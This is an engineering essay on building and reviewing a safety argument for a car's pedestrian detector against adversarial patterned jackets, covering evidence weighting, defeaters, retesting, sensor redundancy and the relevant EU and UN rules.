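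The jacket claim belongs under robustness as a separate requirement. The scope statement belongs in the context that the pattern attaches to the top claim. The justification for the limit supports the AMLAS claim that the model's requirements correctly express the vehicle's requirements. The evidence on data belongs in the data stage, where the data are checked for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Evidence on attack strength belongs in verification, and evidence that the tested model matches the deployed one belongs in deployment.

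Paterson and colleagues' robustness example covers rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, each at three or four levels. A tester could list all 1,728 combinations. The example does not include an attacker, who would look for one of the worst patterns among far more possibilities. A pattern of 20 by 20 pixels, with three colour channels and 256 levels per channel, has 256^1,200 possible versions. An argument about attacks therefore needs an attack budget in its context and evidence about how well the tester searched for the worst patterns.

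Adversarial testing also needs a different rule for test data. In AMLAS, an independent team collects the verification data, and can do so before the model exists. An adversarial pattern depends on the model, so the attack team has to design a new one for every version. The attack team's patterns are needed in addition to the data that Paterson and colleagues ask testers to gather with an "adversarial mindset", by which they mean realistic and difficult scenes, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light.

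### How reviewers weigh the evidence

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, express the step from test to reality as

E(s) > measurement target ⇒ ρ(G) > required performance

Here E(s) is the result on a sample s, and ρ(G) is the probability that the detector meets its guarantee on any input that satisfies the stated assumptions. Reviewers have to decide whether the inference shown by the arrow is justified. Burton and colleagues offer four questions for making this decision and apply them to a method that searches exhaustively for harmful changes to chosen images. The last column of the table applies the same questions to the jacket test.

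| Question | Exhaustive search around chosen images | Jacket test |
|---|---|---|
| Can it find the faults that matter? | Yes, for the changes it defines | Yes, if the attack is strong |
| Does the measure track real performance? | Unclear | Closely, because it counts encounters at the distances where the car must decide |
| Is the sample representative? | Depends on the chosen images | Depends on the crossings, weather, clothing and movement covered |
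| Does the result extend beyond the sample? | No clear method | To similar pedestrians, through the binomial bound, but not to untried attacks |

Their case study shows why a miss count alone can be weak evidence. They trained a network on street photographs and looked for internal features that respond to the lower half of a pedestrian. On 383 test images, ten such features responded in 80–85% of cases when the legs were visible and in 5–25% when the researchers masked them. Counting misses would not have revealed that the network relies on particular body parts. The study does not show how many more pedestrians the network missed with the legs masked, but it raises a doubt about the jacket test. If the detector finds wearers by their legs, the jacket could be far more effective when a parked car hides them.

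Bloomfield and Rushby measure how much a piece of evidence E adds to confidence in a claim C. One of their formulas is

weight = log₁₀ [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of how likely it would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Reviewers can estimate both likelihoods on a rough scale, with 0.9 for "confident", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "surprised". Suppose the claim is that no known method within the budget pushes the miss rate above 6%, and the evidence is that an attack hid only 10 of 300 people. If the claim is true, a reviewer would be confident of seeing this result. If it is false but the tester used a standard attack, the reviewer would be neutral, because weak attacks often fail even against weak detectors. The weight is then log₁₀(0.9/0.5), or 0.26. If an experienced team had adapted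 the attack to the detector, the reviewer would be surprised to see the same result if the claim were false, so the weight rises to log₁₀(0.9/0.1), or 0.95.

Testing a different kind of attack strengthens the safety argument more than repeating the same attack, because reviewers already expect the result of a repeat.

These numbers help to compare pieces of evidence, but they do not combine well into a score for the whole argument. If each of the five sub-claims has a confidence of 95%, multiplying them gives 77%. Deleting the sub-claim about attack strength would raise the product to 81% but make the argument worse. Bloomfield and Rushby report that another team altered the examples of 12 published methods for calculating overall confidence and got implausible results from all 12 methods. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their own multiplication rule for general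 use.

The weight of evidence also depends on who produced it. AMLAS includes a separate claim that verification is independent of development. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, 33 of which require independence, compared with 5 of 26 for software at a much less critical level. For the crossing detector, the people who hold the sealed test set, attack the detector and approve the acceptance value should all work outside the development team, though the attackers still need the weights and a full description of every defence.

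An assessor then decides whether to accept the case. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to review the developer's argument without rebuilding it, but assessors may commission analyses of their own. Commissioning a second team to attack the detector would be worthwhile.

### A stronger attack appears after the test

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer attaches each doubt to the claim it challenges. Until someone resolves the doubt, that claim and every claim that relies on it count as unsupported. Investigators restate the doubt as a specific counter-claim, called a defeater, and collect evidence for or against it. If they refute the defeater, it stays on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the argument or the car or, if the flaw is insignificant, openly accept it as a residual doubt.

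Suppose that three months after the test, researchers publish a way to design jackets that hide twice as many people from a public detector as earlier designs did. A reviewer then records a doubt about the claim that the test's attacks were strong enough, which leaves the top claim of the safety argument unsupported. Whoever has the authority to withdraw the car decides whether it may keep driving itself past crossings during the investigation.

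The reviewer then states the defeater: "The new method, adapted to this detector and kept within the budget, raises the upper bound above 6%." The method fits the budget because it needs only a patterned jacket and 300 of the 500 hours of computing allowed. If it also needed patterned trousers, it would fall outside the budget and the doubt would move to the claim about scope. The attack team designs patterns using the weights of the car's own detector, uses separate images to choose the strongest, prints it and runs 300 new encounters.

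The detector misses 17 people, a measured rate of 5.7%. That is still below the limit, but the upper bound of 8.4% is above it, so the investigators confirm the defeater.

The developer retrains the detector on patterns from the new method. Because this produces a new model, the attack team designs fresh patterns using both the old and new methods and tests the strongest on another 300 people. The detector misses 9, which gives an upper bound of 5.2% on the miss rate. The reviewer marks the defeater as addressed and records what changed.

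An unpublished attack could still be stronger than those tested. Bloomfield and Rushby require that no remaining doubt be able to change the decision, a standard they developed mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls. Attackers have broken so many published defences that a developer could hardly call the doubt about unpublished attacks negligible. The argument should state this doubt and describe how fleet monitoring and the power to withdraw the car would limit the harm.

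### When the detector misses the limit

Retraining is one response to a failed test. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) also considers restricting where the system operates, adding a redundant sensor and catching errors while the system runs. Each response needs evidence beyond the failed test's results.

| Response | New evidence |
|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | New acceptance record, new test at the new distances, proof that the car obeys the restriction |
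| Second sensor | Encounters that both sensors miss under attack, proof that the jacket does not affect the second sensor, rate of false braking |
| Run-time detection of attacks | Share of dangerous misses caught when the attacker targets detector and monitor together, false alarms on ordinary clothes, time left to brake |
| Retraining | Fresh attacks, new pedestrians, clean miss rate, false alarms, new checksums |

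With 300 encounters, at most 11 misses are acceptable, so a second sensor or a monitor would have had to catch at least 6 of the camera's 17 misses. If a LiDAR sensor had detected 12 of the missed people in time, 5 misses would have remained and the upper bound on the car's miss rate would have been 3.5%. Burton calls the share of errors caught in this way diagnostic coverage. The tester has to measure it on the people the camera misses, since a LiDAR sensor that finds 98% of all pedestrians may do worse on those people. The developer also has to choose the combination first and then confirm it on new encounters.

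A monitor that looks for unusual images is unlikely to be enough. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial inputs need dedicated monitors because these inputs are likely to fool general ones. They also note that unusual images can be harmless and familiar-looking ones dangerous, so they judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches and test it separately against each threat.

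Lowering the car's speed gives it more time without changing the model. But the attack team still has to redesign the pattern, because a slower car can confirm the pedestrian at closer range, where some printed patterns work best. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing safety argument will be possible without such restrictions.

### What the law requires in late 2026

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. In the European Union it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and must assess the risks to each vehicle type, take proportionate measures to reduce them and test that those measures work. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

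The regulation sets no miss rate, and whether it covers a patterned jacket is debatable. It defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and its list of example threats includes interference with sensors but not patterned clothing. A developer who includes the jacket in the risk assessment will not have to argue after an accident that the regulation didn't cover it.

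Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and explicitly mentions inputs designed to make a model err. It can apply to a detector in a type-approved car only indirectly, through vehicle rules. Article 2(2) removes most of the Act's direct obligations for products under certain older laws, including the EU regulations on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components under those regulations.

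Under amendments adopted in 2026, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start in 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) adds that the Act will no longer apply directly to products under the Machinery Regulation, and mentions autonomous vehicles among them. This change affects a driverless truck in a warehouse, but an ordinary road car comes under the type-approval rules instead.

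The example crossing is in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply. A developer who sells the same car in several countries can still build one argument, with a separate list of legal requirements for each country.

### Whether one number belongs in the argument

Burton reads ISO 21448 as requiring a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal. Fixing the number before the test prevents anyone from choosing it afterwards and gives an independent team something definite to check.

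The case against setting a numerical acceptance value rests partly on experience. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues built a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They conclude in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that developers cannot derive definite performance requirements for the model at the outset, and recommend refining them through repeated cycles of testing and improvement. Paterson and colleagues think a single threshold is rarely possible, because a safe detector has to balance several measures. Burton adds that nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, so any failure rate is only an approximation. Attacks make this problem worse because the attacker chooses the situation.

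The objection from Kurzidem and colleagues is convincing at the start of development, when a provisional target is enough. By the acceptance test, the team knows how the car brakes and what its other sensors do, and can fix a value for that version. The separate limits on clean misses and false alarms already meet the objection from Paterson and colleagues. Neither objection is a good reason to test without a limit. The detector should have to meet the acceptance value, and the five sub-claims determine whether meeting it supports the safety argument.

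### When to test again

The safety argument applies to one version of the detector in one set of conditions, so the developer should list in advance the events that would require a review of it.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, confidence threshold, image processing or numerical precision | Attack design and the full test |
| New camera or windscreen | Filmed encounters, and new attacks if the boxes differ |
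| Stronger published attack within the budget | Attack design on the car's detector, then new encounters |
| More than one attacked encounter in 1,000 | Acceptance value, then comparison with the existing result |
| New country, season or operating hours | Threat analysis, data check and tests for the new conditions |
| Collision or near miss with an unreported pedestrian | Investigation, then every claim that it contradicts |

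The car cannot record a pedestrian it never detects, but it can record late detections. If the camera first detects someone at 15 metres on a clear, straight road, the developer should find out why it did not detect them at 50 metres. Disagreements between sensors can reveal similar cases.

Monitoring can also uncover hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. This hazard became apparent only in use, and the developers then had to revisit the hazard analysis. A yearly review of the whole argument for the crossing detector would fit the reporting cycle of Regulation 155, with an immediate review after any event in the table.
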